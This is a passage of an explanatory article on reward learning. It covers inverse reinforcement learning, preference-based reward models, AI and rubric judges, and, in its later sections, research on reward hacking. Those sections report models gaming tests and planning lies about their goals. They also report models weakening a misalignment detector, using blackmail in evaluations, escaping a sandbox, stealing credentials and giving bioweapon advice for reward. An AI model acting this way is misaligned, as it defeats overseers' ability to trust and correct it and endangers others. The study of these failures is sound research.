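The rewards (0, 0, 1) satisfy all three and match the obvious interpretation that the expert wants to be in the right-hand cell. But (0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5) also satisfy all three, because every policy is optimal when all states give the same reward. So does (−1, 0, 0), under which the expert only wants to leave the left-hand cell.

Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and dealt with it by adding a preference among the candidate reward functions. Their algorithm picks the one under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by the largest total margin. It limits the size of rewards and subtracts a penalty of λ times the sum of their absolute values. In the corridor, the margins add up to 3.8r₃ − 1.8r₂ − 2r₁. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the algorithm returns (−1, −1, 1) without a penalty and (0, 0, 1) when λ is between 2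 and 3.8. Above 3.8, it returns all zeros again. Favouring simple rewards is reasonable, but it adds no evidence about what the expert wanted.

People usually supply a few trajectories rather than a complete policy. Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from trajectories by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features and estimating returns from samples. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe it as not very practical but an important first step.

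### Matching features instead of recovering the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to imitate the expert without settling which reward is the true one. They assume that the reward is R(s) = w·f(s), where f(s) is a list of known features and w a list of unknown weights. For driving, the features might indicate which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. Let μ(π) be the expected discounted sum of the features under policy π:

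μ(π) = E[f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + …].

The expected return is then w·μ(π). If the learner's feature totals are within distance ε of the expert's, the two returns differ by at most ε for every w of length 1 or less. The learner can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing the weights.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and adds it to the collection. When no weights give the expert a margin above ε, some mixture of the collected policies matches the expert's features closely enough.

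Abbeel and Ng prove that this takes a limited number of rounds, and they also bound how many demonstrations are sufficient. The second bound is very conservative. For 15 features, γ = 0.99, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, it comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. In their driving simulator, they used one two-minute demonstration for each of five driving styles. One style was to hit as many cars as possible, and the learned policy hit cars about as often as the demonstrator did. The designer still had a role, since the researchers chose one policy from 30 rounds by looking at the results.

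Matching features leaves a different ambiguity, because many policies can have the same feature totals. It also fits awkwardly with human demonstrators, who are inconsistent. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best policy with a probability for every path. Among all distributions that match the demonstrated features, they choose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond the match. When the outcomes of actions are certain, it has the form

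P(path) = e^(w·f(path)) / Z,

where f(path) adds up the features along the path and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a slightly worse path is only slightly less likely, so an imperfect demonstration doesn't rule out a sensible reward. Training raises the probability of the demonstrated paths. The direction in which to adjust the weights is simply the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals the model expects.

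Ziebart and colleagues applied this to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map of over 300,000 road segments. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. The model's most likely route between the start and end of a new trip shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route. A margin-based method reached 75.3%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. The gain over the fastest-route rule, which needs no learning, is modest, but the model also gives a penalty for each kind of road and turn, which a designer would otherwise have to guess.

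### Choosing between two clips

Demonstrations are no use for a task that nobody can perform, such as moving a simulated robot with many joints. People may still recognise good behaviour when they see it. In preference-based reward learning, a person watches two clips and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects these choices to a reward. If the reward model gives the steps of the first clip a total of R₁ and those of the second a total of R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

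P(first preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two paths to choose from. If the totals are 2 and 1, the chance that the person picks the first clip is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is 73%. Totals of 12 and 11 also give 73%, since only the difference counts. Totals of 4 and 2 give 88%.

Training fits the reward model by lowering −log P for the choice the person made. If the first clip's total is 2 and the second's is 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first clip and 1.31 if they picked the second. In the second case, training moves the totals closer together and eventually makes the second clip's total larger. If people picked the first clip in 73 of 100 comparisons of this pair, a difference of 1 would fit best. The model has to give a number to every step, although people only judge whole clips.

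*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the method work with deep networks. While the agent trained on the current reward model, people compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the system refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The system trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions varied most, though in some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

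They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This adjustment only lowers the 73% above to 71%, but it has a large effect when someone clicks the wrong option in an obvious pair. If the totals differ by 10, the plain formula gives a wrong click a probability of about 0.00005, while the adjusted formula gives it about 0.05. Without the adjustment, a few careless clicks could distort the whole model.

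On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Agents trained with 1,400 comparisons generated from the real reward did slightly better than those trained on it directly, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent beat one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's score. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

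Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The early clips had not shown how the agents would later play, so the reward model had learned only part of the goal. They addressed this by asking for comparisons throughout training.

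The best-known use today is in training chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, where the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rank answers to the same prompt. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single numerical score, and developers fit it with the same formula. They then train the chatbot to raise this score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty helps limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Developers also replace some human choices with AI-generated preferences.

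### Who supplies the features of the reward?

Abbeel and Ng's method learns the weights, but someone has to write the features. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup across a table, and its reward features are the height of the cup and how far it tilts. A person pushes the arm aside to keep it away from a laptop, raising it slightly. No combination of weights can express "keep away from the laptop". The weights that best fit the push reward a higher cup, so the arm carries the cup higher but still passes over the laptop.

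One way to reduce this burden is to build new features out of simple ones. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) combine supplied components with logical "and". They tested this on a simulated highway with two kinds of driver, one of whom speeds but slows down near police cars. A weighted sum of "fast" and "near police" cannot express this behavior, because it gives speeding the same value everywhere. Adding the combined feature "fast and near police" lets the reward give speeding a lower value near police cars.

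| Method | Wrong predictions, lawful driver | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 0% | 2.41 |
| Levine and colleagues | 22.9% | 2.31 |
| Margin-based method with added features | 24.1% | 2.41 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 1.05 |

A policy can match an expert's summary numbers and still behave differently. The policy in the third row matched the expert's average speed exactly, but on video it sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which the expert avoided. The researchers had also helped it by telling it to start from the speed feature.

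Levine and colleagues' method still depends on hand-made components. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) adds that the method does not suit continuous states and works only for rewards that can be expressed as logical combinations.

A neural network can construct its own features from the raw state. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) used this approach for robots. It noted that such flexible functions lack the structure that hand-designed features usually impose, and it added terms to the training objective to compensate. Bobu and colleagues point out that a single demonstration of keeping a cup away from a laptop is also consistent with wanting the cup upright or preferring curved paths, so the robot needs many varied demonstrations to distinguish these preferences. Chatbot reward models have an advantage because pretraining on text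 gives them useful features before they are trained on human comparisons of answers.

An earlier paper, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), has people teach the missing feature directly. The robot first estimates how well its existing features explain a person's correction. If the correction looks close to random under every choice of weights, the robot treats a feature as missing and asks for feature traces. To teach "near the laptop", a person places the arm above the laptop and leads it away, so that the feature falls steadily along the path. Every pair of points on the path gives a comparison, and the robot uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a network to these comparisons, this time for one feature instead of the whole reward. A trace of 39 points, the average in the paper's experiments, yields 741 comparisons.

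On a real robot arm, rewards learned this way were closer to the true reward than those from a network trained on demonstrations, for every amount of data tested. The researchers then asked 12 people to teach three features in a simulator. Rewards built on these features still beat the network, even though the network was trained on expert demonstrations from the physical robot. But all 12 people had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. A real user would first have to realise which feature the robot was missing, and might not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. The 2022 study extended the method to teaching every feature from scratch, but its results for novices in simulation were less clear.

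People often find it easier to say what matters in words. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks people which option they prefer, such as which flight to book, and which features matter to them. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model compares a demonstration with the best behaviour under the robot's current reward and names a feature that could account for the difference, such as the right height for watering a plant. The algorithm adds the feature to the reward, refits the weights, checks the new reward against the demonstrations, and repeats.

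*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to identify which parts of the state are irrelevant to a person's instruction, then trains the reward model not to rely on them. In tests with simulated people, this matched or beat a reward model that received the instruction as an ordinary input, which could still pick up accidental correlations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) separates the roles of language and demonstrations more clearly, using spoken or written corrections to determine the features and demonstrations to set their weights.

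Language models now do much of the guessing about which features are likely to matter. They are less helpful with a preference peculiar to one person, unless that person mentions it.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In the three-cell corridor, several reward functions led to the same policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that reward functions are often only partially identifiable, meaning that several fit the data equally well even when there is infinite data. They work out which reward functions remain possible for each common kind of data, including demonstrations and comparisons.

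For a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model, the leftover ambiguity has a simple form. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, any function V of the state gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly:

R(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The last two terms are potential-based shaping with potential −V. Observing the demonstrator for longer gives a better estimate of π but no information about V.

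This ambiguity may be harmless if the reward is only used to train a policy, because shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Skalse and colleagues make this idea precise. Data is good enough for a given use if all the reward functions consistent with it lead to the same result in that use.

The reply fails when the task changes. Suppose a button always opened a door in training, and the learned reward includes the shaping terms, with a potential of 1 for an open door and 0 for a closed one. With γ = 0.9, pressing the button while the door is closed gives a reward of 0.9. If the button is broken in a new building, the learned reward still gives 0.9 per press, because that value was calculated for a button that opens the door, and the agent can keep pressing forever. New actions cause a similar problem. If the agent in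 the three-cell corridor can also stand still, the rewards (0, 0, 1) send it to the right-hand cell, while (−1, 0, 0) let it stop in the middle.

Even adding a constant to the learned reward can change which behaviour earns the most. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal an extra 0.1 per step, because both clips gain the same amount. In the ten-step corridor of the shaping example, where episodes end at the goal or after 100 steps, the extra 0.1 gives an agent that walks straight to the goal a total of 2 and one that wanders without arriving a total of 10. Christiano and colleagues removed endings that depend on the agent's behaviour, because ending an episode when the robot falls reveals part of the task. This also made an added constant harmless in their experiments, but many real tasks end when the agent finishes.

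The scale of a learned reward matters once a designer adds another term to it. Multiplying the learned reward by ten does not change the best policy when it is the only reward, but can change it when there is also a fixed penalty of, say, 5 for breaking something. If a shortcut breaks something and earns a learned reward of 1, the penalty outweighs the gain and the agent avoids it. After the multiplication, the shortcut earns 10, so the agent takes it.

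A wrong model of human error can also make the learner confident in the wrong reward. Suppose a person always takes a snack within reach instead of walking ten steps to a meal. The snack is worth 1 to them and the meal 5, but they discount rewards by γ = 0.8 per step, so the distant meal is worth only 5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.54. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 will infer that the meal is worth less than 1.11, since otherwise a patient person would have walked to it. Seeing the same choice repeatedly will make the learner more confident in this wrong estimate.

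Comparisons have the same weakness. The 10% allowance for random answers accounts for occasional slips, but if most people make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference. Raters can also judge only what a clip shows. Christiano and colleagues dropped the usual penalty for large motor forces from their robot tasks because people could not see those forces. When the camera angle hid depth, people rewarded a robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

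## Can an AI model judge the agent in place of people?

Christiano and colleagues collected between 700 and 5,500 human comparisons for each task, and every new task needed a new set. A pretrained AI model can make these judgments instead of people. Depending on the method, it scores images against a written goal, picks the better of two clips, or checks an answer against a list of criteria. In coding and mathematics, designers often use a fixed test, a program that checks the agent's work and returns pass or fail.

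A learned judge can misread its input, and training can teach the agent to produce whatever the judge overrates. A fixed test gives consistent results but covers only what its author thought of, and an agent that can run code may be able to tamper with the test.

### Similarity between an image and a written goal

The simplest visual reward comes from models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained it on images and their captions with a contrastive loss, so an image and a text that match get embeddings pointing in similar directions. If u is the embedding of the agent's current image and v the embedding of the written goal, the reward is their cosine similarity:

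r = u·v / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) gives the example of MineCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on Minecraft videos, which scores how well the player's view matches a goal such as "collect wood".

These scores are noisy. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL-VLM-F* that the scores' accuracy depends heavily on how the designer words the goal and how closely the agent's images resemble the model's training data. Suppose the goal is "an open drawer", and the similarity is 0.26 for a closed drawer, 0.25 for a half-open one and 0.29 for an open one. The agent then loses reward when it starts to pull. If the episode ends once the drawer is open, the agent also earns more by waiting beside the closed drawer than by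 opening it, because it keeps collecting reward at every step, as with the extra 0.1 per step in the corridor.

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) compared descriptions of the task of opening an app on an Android phone and found that more specific ones, such as "Screenshot of [the app] on Android", worked better. Agents trained only on the visual reward also improved on the true reward, although a gap remained. The true reward never fell while the visual reward rose, but the researchers note that this held only within their training budget.

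### Comparing and rating images

Larger vision-language models can answer questions about images, so Wang and colleagues used one in place of Christiano's human raters. The designer writes one sentence describing the goal. While the agent trains, their system, RL-VLM-F, repeatedly draws two images at random from the agent's recent experience and has the model describe how well each achieves the goal. A second prompt has the model turn this description into a label of 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference. The system discards pairs labelled −1 and fits a reward model to the rest with the Bradley–Terry formula. It then recalculates the rewards of all stored experience and continues training the agent.

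On seven simulated tasks, including folding cloth and straightening a rope, this method worked substantially better than using CLIP similarity or asking the model for a score between 0 and 1. Folding cloth is a good test because a reward written in code would have to track many points on the fabric. But the model, like Christiano's raters, can judge only what the images show.

*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) goes back to absolute ratings and argues that they use each query more efficiently than comparisons do. It also fits a reward model to the ratings, which smooths out some of the noise in individual answers.

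An AI judge can miss a success (a false negative) or reward behaviour that did not achieve the goal (a false positive). *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that false positives are more common and probably more harmful. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts to open a drawer, and the judge recognises 80% of those successes and gives each a reward of 1. The agent then averages 0.24 per episode. If the judge also passes half of the clips in which the gripper only covers the handle, the agent can average 0.5 by covering the handle every time.

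A stricter threshold reduces this risk. *VLAW* (2026) found that its visual judge was too optimistic when it answered yes or no directly, so the method counted an attempt as a success only when the probability the judge assigned to "yes" exceeded 0.8. This produced far fewer false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

### Reward models for robots in general

In 2026, two groups trained vision-language models to judge robots, so that one reward model could serve many tasks. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score a video of a whole attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). They chose this scale after a simulation experiment in which policies trained on learned progress scores did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, while policies trained on learned success-or-failure scores did much worse.

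Most robot datasets contain mainly successes, which teach a judge little about failure. To add failures and partial successes, Lee and colleagues paired the same videos with different instructions. A clip of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for its original instruction, partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf", and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short to make unfinished attempts. Without these added examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

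They then tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose scores people had verified. RoboReward 8B, the larger of their two models, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, averaged 0.91. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Accuracy also varied widely between robots and camera views, and RoboReward 8B's error reached 1.39 on one two-armed robot.

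In simulation, more accurate judges produced better policies (a correlation of 0.83). Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on two tasks and measured success over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

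Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode, so the person had to judge at least 86 episodes per task. Using the visual judge eliminated that work but reduced performance somewhat, although the gap between 50% and 75% is only five attempts out of 20.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot to estimate progress at every frame. For successful demonstrations, the judge learns to predict progress that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Failed attempts have no such target because nobody has marked how far they got, so the judge learns to rank successes above them instead. The training also includes parts of successful videos played backwards, to teach the judge that progress can be undone.

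The ranking score is 1 when a judge puts all attempts in the right order and −1 when it reverses them. Training only on absolute progress scores gave a ranking score of 0.31 on unfamiliar robots and scenes. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

On a real robot, 10,000 steps of training with Robometer raised success on a single-stage task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for the smaller RoboReward model. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward stayed at 20%. People still had to put the objects back between attempts.

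### Written principles and rubrics

AI feedback for language models began with written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a language model picks between two answers to a prompt according to a principle, such as choosing the less harmful one. These choices replace human judgments of harmlessness in training a reward model, while people still compare answers for helpfulness. The same short list of principles applies to every prompt, so it doesn't specify what a good answer to a particular medical question should contain.

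A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for questions in medicine and science. A judge model then decides whether an answer meets each item. If c_j is 1 when the answer meets item j and 0 when it does not, and w_j is the item's weight, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k).

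Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and items about avoiding a common mistake 0.9. If someone writes that they hit their head an hour ago and have vomited twice since, a rubric for the reply might have three items with a total weight of 2.0.

| Reply | Go to an emergency department now (1.0) | Do not drive yourself (0.7) | Note when symptoms began (0.3) | Reward |
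|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 0.50 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | 0.85 |

Reply B leaves out the most important advice and gets the same reward as reply A. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but it is harder to see where the reward comes from.

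On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, models trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's direct rating without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in training and also graded this test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. This is less of a concern for the 7% relative gain on multiple-choice science questions.

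In a separate comparison on 1,000 of the conversations, the researchers varied who wrote the training rubrics. Physicians' rubrics led to a score of 34.8%. Rubrics from a language model led to 35.9% when it wrote them with access to a reference answer, and 32.0% when it didn't have one. A language model can therefore write the rubrics in place of physicians, but it still benefits from expert answers.

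Most of the human work that an AI judge saves is grading. Gunjal and colleagues generated 16 answers for each of about 20,000 prompts per subject. A single pass over one subject would produce 320,000 answers and, with 7 items to grade in each answer, require more than 2.2 million verdicts.

### How accurate are rubric judges?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared the verdicts of possible judges with the majority verdict of a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table gives shares of all rubric items. "Wrongly passed" means that the judge accepted an item that the panel rejected.

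| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly passed | Agreement, science | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but they are also models and may share blind spots with the judges. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, that evaluating models with other models adds uncertainty unless someone checks the results against human judgement or success at the task.

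A judge's accuracy before training is also a poor predictor of its reliability during training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the items each judge had newly begun to accept and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini in medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model kept improving.

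The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly accepted items by cause. In 36% of them, the item had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. The remaining 29% were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that lacked the required claim. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme form it calls vacuous credit, in which a judge gives high marks to empty assurances and generic safety advice that contain none of the required content.

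Both judges made almost the same mix of errors, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Using a better judge therefore reduces the problem, but each verdict costs more, so many developers train with cheap judges.

### Higher scores and worse answers

A judge that applies every rubric item correctly can still reward a bad answer if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model's answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

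About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The trained model's answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to the weighted sum. In its experiments, training on medical rubrics raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. But the model's score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote to check whether an answer gets the main decision right. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case.

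The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

Their remedy is to group related items and give credit only when an answer meets the whole group. If the first two items in the head-injury rubric form a group, reply B drops from 0.50 to 0.15 and reply C keeps its 0.85. But reply A drops to 0, even though it contains the most important advice. Grouping the medical items without changing their wording recovered a third of the loss, whereas cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none. In the full method, each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying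 urgent care. This method raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

On writing tasks, two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. The judges disagreed on science tasks, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%, so it is hard to say whether training helped there.

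Rubrics written by language models can also contain errors. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) used questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by the model Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one item for the answer 0.0%, as if a lack of evidence meant the drug had no effect. An answer that followed the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no such probability scored 36.

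Across 150 such questions and 11 models writing the rubrics, between 8% and 26% of rubrics scored a misleading answer at least as high as the honest one. These rates depend on which model decides what counts as misleading. On a harder set of 45 questions, changing only that model raised the rate for one rubric-writing model from 33% to 76%.

Several 2026 methods try to limit the damage. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random rubric items at each training step, so the rubric varies during training.

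### Fixed tests and generated checkers

In coding and mathematics, the reward often comes from running a program's tests or comparing an answer with the known solution. In Gunjal's formula, this is a rubric with one item, checked by a program. Long-winded or reassuring text does not help the agent pass. But if a test checks only the final result, a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that uses rubrics alongside fixed tests to penalise faulty steps.

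A model can also write the checker. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) have a vision-language model write programs that check an agent's progress, because running the model on every frame would slow training too much. They report that these programs were very accurate in a range of environments and could train agents better than the original sparse reward. The Reward Design Agent, by contrast, uses a visual judge to revise reward code. A generated checker takes little compute to run and people can inspect its code, but a mistake in it repeats on every attempt. For example, if a generated test expects the wrong output, every correct program fails and an agent can earn the reward only by cheating.

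An agent can pass a fixed test without doing the task if the test covers too few cases or if the agent can interfere with it. For example, if three tests each check a sorting function on one list, a program can pass by recognising the three lists and returning stored answers. A program can also pass by exiting with the success code before any check runs.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects recent cases of reward hacking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that a model cheated in 80% of attempts at one task. Adding "Please do not reward hack" to the prompt lowered this to 70%, but asking the model to use only methods the designer likely intended raised it to 95%. In June 2026, the coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark. According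 to the audit, 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer rather than working one out.

Making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating, but some agents then look for other ways to cheat. When Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried other commands to get around the block. It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites two studies that generally found that they do, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third that found the opposite.

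### Anthropic's study of cheating in training

An agent that cheats to pass tests produces bad code, and rewarding the cheating during training can also change how the agent behaves in other situations. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025.

The researchers started with a pretrained language model and taught it ways to cheat on coding tests, either through extra training documents or through hints in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks that could be passed with these tricks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the tasks were real environments from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. They had never trained or instructed it to deceive anyone. They next tested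 it in situations that had little to do with passing tests.

The misbehaviour had spread. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how the model responded when someone asked about its goals. In its written reasoning, it named hacking Anthropic's servers as its real goal, then planned a plausible lie about wanting to help people. The model also cooperated with imagined malicious users. When the researchers had it help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what a model's developers intend.

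MacDiarmid and colleagues tested several remedies. After ordinary training from human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation, where most of that training took place, but remained misaligned in programming tasks. Anyone who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem. More varied safety training worked better. Preventing the cheating also worked better, but it is hard to find and close every loophole.

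The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt told the model that cheating on these tests was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating led to the most misalignment. The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions learns to disregard what people want in other situations too, while a model that cheats with permission is still following instructions and doesn't learn this. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the technique when training Claude, in case some cheating goes undetected.

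It is hard to say how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose environments with known loopholes and told the model about them. Inoculation prompting also leaves the faulty reward in place, so it limits how far the cheating spreads but does not teach the model to solve the task.

### Replications and a larger model

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions failed. As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on misalignment evaluations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that monitors its behaviour. In another, it could frame a colleague for a financial violation to gain more influence. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same on these evaluations as models that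 had never learned to cheat.

They then tried to teach the permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model endorsed this view when asked and defended it in debate. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model without the documents. Its training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. Getting a model to state the same belief beforehand therefore does not reproduce the effect of the prompt.

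The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed outside these two studies. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit on the models it tested. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated on nearly every training problem under an inoculation prompt, but almost never cheated after the researchers removed it. That experiment measured only whether the cheating continued. Rogero says that the method has known gaps and that nobody fully understands why it works.

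In the Anthropic follow-up *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader would reward doing so. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

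In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that rewarded cheating in training could plausibly contribute to such incidents. Unlike the 2025 study, theirs found no sabotage of safety research. The model misbehaved when this could earn a high score but appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader, which made its misalignment very hard to detect with standard tests.

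## How does automatic search for a reward function work?

Reward search looks for an explicit formula or short program to score behaviour, whereas reward models and AI judges use a neural network. It proposes reward functions, trains an agent on each, measures the agents with the task metric, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Researchers were doing this more than a decade before language models could write reward code. An experiment from 2009 shows why the best reward can differ from the task metric.

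### A hungry agent that needs water

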